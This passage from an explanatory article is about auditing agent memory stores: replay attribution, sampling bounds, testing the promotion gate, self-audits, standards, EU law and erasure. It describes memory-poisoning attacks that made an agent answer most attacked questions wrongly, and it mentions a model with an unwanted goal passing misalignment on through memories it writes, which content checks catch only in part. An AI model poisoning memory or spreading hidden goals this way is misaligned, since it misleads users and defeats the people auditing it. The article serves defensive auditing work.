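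In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, a fifth of the memories were poisoned and the agent answered 70% of the attacked questions wrongly. Removing the audit's top-ranked items reduced this error rate to zero. Deleting the same number of items at random resulted in a rate of 74%, and deleting the most frequently retrieved items resulted in 67%. With DeepSeek, 10% of the answers were still wrong after the audit.

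This is good evidence that replay can find the source of a known failure. But Tan and colleagues picked the items using failures on the same tasks they later used to measure the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks. All three of their models were also old by late 2026.

The result depends on how the auditor removes the item. If the auditor deletes it from the store, the search may return another note in its place. This is the right test for deciding whether to delete the item. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) instead removes one document from the list the agent saw and reuses the logged run up to that point, which better shows what the document contributed on that occasion.

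Testing every item would take far too many runs. With 10,000 items, ten tasks per item and five runs per task, the auditor would need 500,000, plus the runs with the memory unchanged. It makes more sense to start from a harmful event and test only the items the agent had loaded, provided the log lists them. Replay also needs a safe copy of the environment, so that repeating a task doesn't, for example, send a customer the same email again.

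### When replay misleads

Agents vary from run to run, even with identical input. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) attributes some of this variation to the hardware, because the way a server groups requests and rounds numbers can change a model's output. Fixing the random seed therefore doesn't make every replay identical.

Suppose an agent fails at a task half the time, whatever is in its memory. If an auditor removes a suspicious note and repeats a failed run once, the run has an even chance of succeeding, and the auditor could easily blame the note for the original failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which replays single actions instead of memories, guards against this mistake with a placebo. It continues the run five times with a changed action and five times with the original one, and counts only the difference between the two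 sets of results.

Five runs with a note and five without it can detect only large effects. If the task succeeds in four of five runs without the note and one of five with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten. The auditor should repeat the comparison on other tasks before deleting a note that seems useful.

A result of zero can also mislead. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends equally on a retrieved value and a later action. The action normally follows the value but does the opposite one time in ten, and then the two influences cancel out. In those cases, changing the value while keeping all later randomness the same has no effect on the outcome, even though the value mattered. Mahale chose equal weights as the worst case, so exact cancellation should be rare,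 but one replay with an unchanged outcome isn't enough to rule out a note's influence.

Items with overlapping effects are harder to score, as with the two skills in the previous section. If a note and a script each lead the agent to reset the shared database, the agent will still reset it when only one is removed. A Shapley value handles this by averaging the effect of adding an item over every possible order in which the items could be added. Whichever of the two is added first adds all the harm and the other adds none, so each gets a score of one half.

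Twenty items have about a million combinations to test. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random trials, though it does this for the steps of a run, not for memories. An auditor can test the ten refund notes more simply by removing all ten at once. *ReplayLens* (2026) mentions a method that compares an entry's effect on its own with its effect alongside the rest of the memory. This comparison could show the auditor which entries to group.

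If replay isn't practical, reading the transcript can at least narrow down the possible causes of an agent's action. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) gives the example of a memory that recommends adding a delay between retries. If the agent had already planned the delay before it received the memory, the delay isn't attributed to the memory. If the agent had only wondered whether it needed one, the cause is undetermined. If the delay first came up in the memory and the agent then added it, the agent acted on the memory. This method doesn't establish whether the agent would have found the same solution anyway.

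### How many items to check

Replay starts from a known problem. To estimate how many bad items are in the store, the auditor can draw a random sample and have people check it. If a share *p* of the items is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen items and finds no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the store is bad. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 items, again with no bad ones. A store of 10,000 items could pass the 100-item check and still contain about 300 bad ones.

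The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every bad item. If the reviewer misses half of them, the bound for 100 items rises to about 6%. Reviewers may well miss that many, since GovMem's two reviewers often disagreed about the same candidates.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare but dangerous items. If the store contains 200 scripts, a sample of 100 items will include about two of them. The auditor should check scripts separately, and perhaps check every script that can delete data.

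A sample of the store shows what got in, but an auditor can test the gate more directly by submitting candidates they know are bad. If the gate admits 4 of 50, its leak rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%. The planted candidates should arrive through the same channels as real bad ones and be about as hard to recognise. The auditor should run the test on a copy of the system so that no planted candidates end up in the real memory.

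The false-promotion rate differs from the leak rate because it also depends on how many of the real candidates are good. In the first section's example, where 40 of 100 candidates are good, an 8% leak rate would make about 15% of the promoted items bad.

The auditor should also sample what the gate rejected. Suppose it promoted 300 candidates, of which 270 were good, and rejected 1,000. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen rejects are good, the gate probably rejected about 50 good candidates, which puts its recall at about 84%. With a sample this small, anything from 71% to 92% is plausible. The auditor can't make this estimate if the operator keeps only a count of the rejections.

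### Can a model audit its own memories?

A model can do some of this work much more cheaply than a person, and the most readily available model is usually the one that wrote the memories. MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues' memory system for coding agents, uses a separate conversation in the same agent software to review each exchange. The review classifies each loaded memory by whether it shaped the work, was violated, didn't apply or had no visible effect. MemoSync labels these verdicts "audit-found" and the agent's own citations "self-reported". In the paper's worked example, the review catches a payment amount that violates a stored rule.

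Auditing in a separate conversation reduces the pressure to defend earlier work and can reveal violations that the agent didn't mention. But the same model is likely to misread a page the same way twice, as with ConsistencyGate. The problem is worse if the model that wrote the memory has an unwanted goal. Accurate provenance will only confirm that the model wrote the memory, and *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* reports that checking the content catches only part of what such a model passes on.

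It seems reasonable to let the writing model flag suspicious items, but not certify that the memory is clean. A person or a different model should do the final check, using the original sources instead of the writer's summary. Different models can make the same mistakes, so the auditor should measure how many errors the checker finds. The best test cases are mistakes the writing model actually made. Errors a person inserted might be easy for the writing model to spot, which would make it look like a better auditor than it is.

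An audit also needs some independence from the team that runs the agent. If that team keeps the log, picks the sample and decides which items count as bad, an outsider has to take its word for the result.

### What standards and law ask for

As of late 2026, these records have no settled standard. Infantado and Leroux's design is an individual draft from July 2026, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft expires on 20 January 2027 and is not an IETF standard. Its "Promote" operation turns an agent's working memory into a durable object, links the object to its source and records both changes in the log. The draft doesn't specify what evidence justifies a promotion, and it leaves hash chains optional.

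It also describes sealed snapshots for testing, which fix the memory's contents and can also fix the clock and random seed. These would make replays much easier to compare, but they can't remove variation caused by the hardware.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists memory poisoning as agent risk ASI06. Its open-source software for this risk, Agent Memory Guard, reached version 0.3.1 on 25 August 2026. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes the software as an industry reference for integrity checks, policy enforcement, snapshots and rollback. Operators can choose to use it, but it creates no legal duty.

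Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Mahale's draft paper of September 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, has applied since 2 August 2026. People can therefore ask for an explanation 16 months before the law requires the logs that could support it.

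Mahale also doubts that the required records will be enough to establish what caused a decision. In a simple simulation, one method for finding the responsible step identified the agent's final action, and another usually identified the earlier retrieval. The two methods gave different results in 52 of 60 runs, and both results were defensible. A company that uses such a method to explain a decision should therefore state which question it used the method to answer.

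### Complete logs and the right to deletion

An auditor wants the log to keep everything, but a customer may ask the company to delete the data it holds about them, and in some cases has a legal right to this. *Always-On Agents* points out that if a log is meant to block all changes, the company can't grant such a request without breaking that rule.

One solution is to keep the personal content out of the chain. In aiAuthZ, each entry's digest covers the decision and a digest of the content, while the content is stored in a separate encrypted field. The operator can erase that field and the chain still verifies. Infantado and Leroux similarly allow a "tombstone", an entry that shows a memory existed and was deleted, but not what it said.

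The remaining digest can still reveal the deleted text. If the text was only a phone number, someone could compute the digest of every possible number until one matches. Mixing a secret key into each digest prevents this as long as the operator destroys the key along with the content. The sources and the reviewer's name can also be personal data, so erasing only the note may not be enough.

OpenClaw's `memory forget` command marks a session as forgotten and removes the entries that it can trace to that session, along with the records of their origin. It deletes the whole entry even if the entry also draws on other sessions. However, it keeps the original transcript and can't find paraphrases that it never tracked, so an owner who needs to erase everything has to look for those separately.

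After a proper deletion, an auditor can still confirm when the gate promoted the note, which version of the gate was in use and who reviewed it. They can no longer judge whether the note was true or replay a task with it. If the operator checked a random sample of notes before the deletion, it can keep the verdicts without the text, and so keep its estimate of the gate's error rate.
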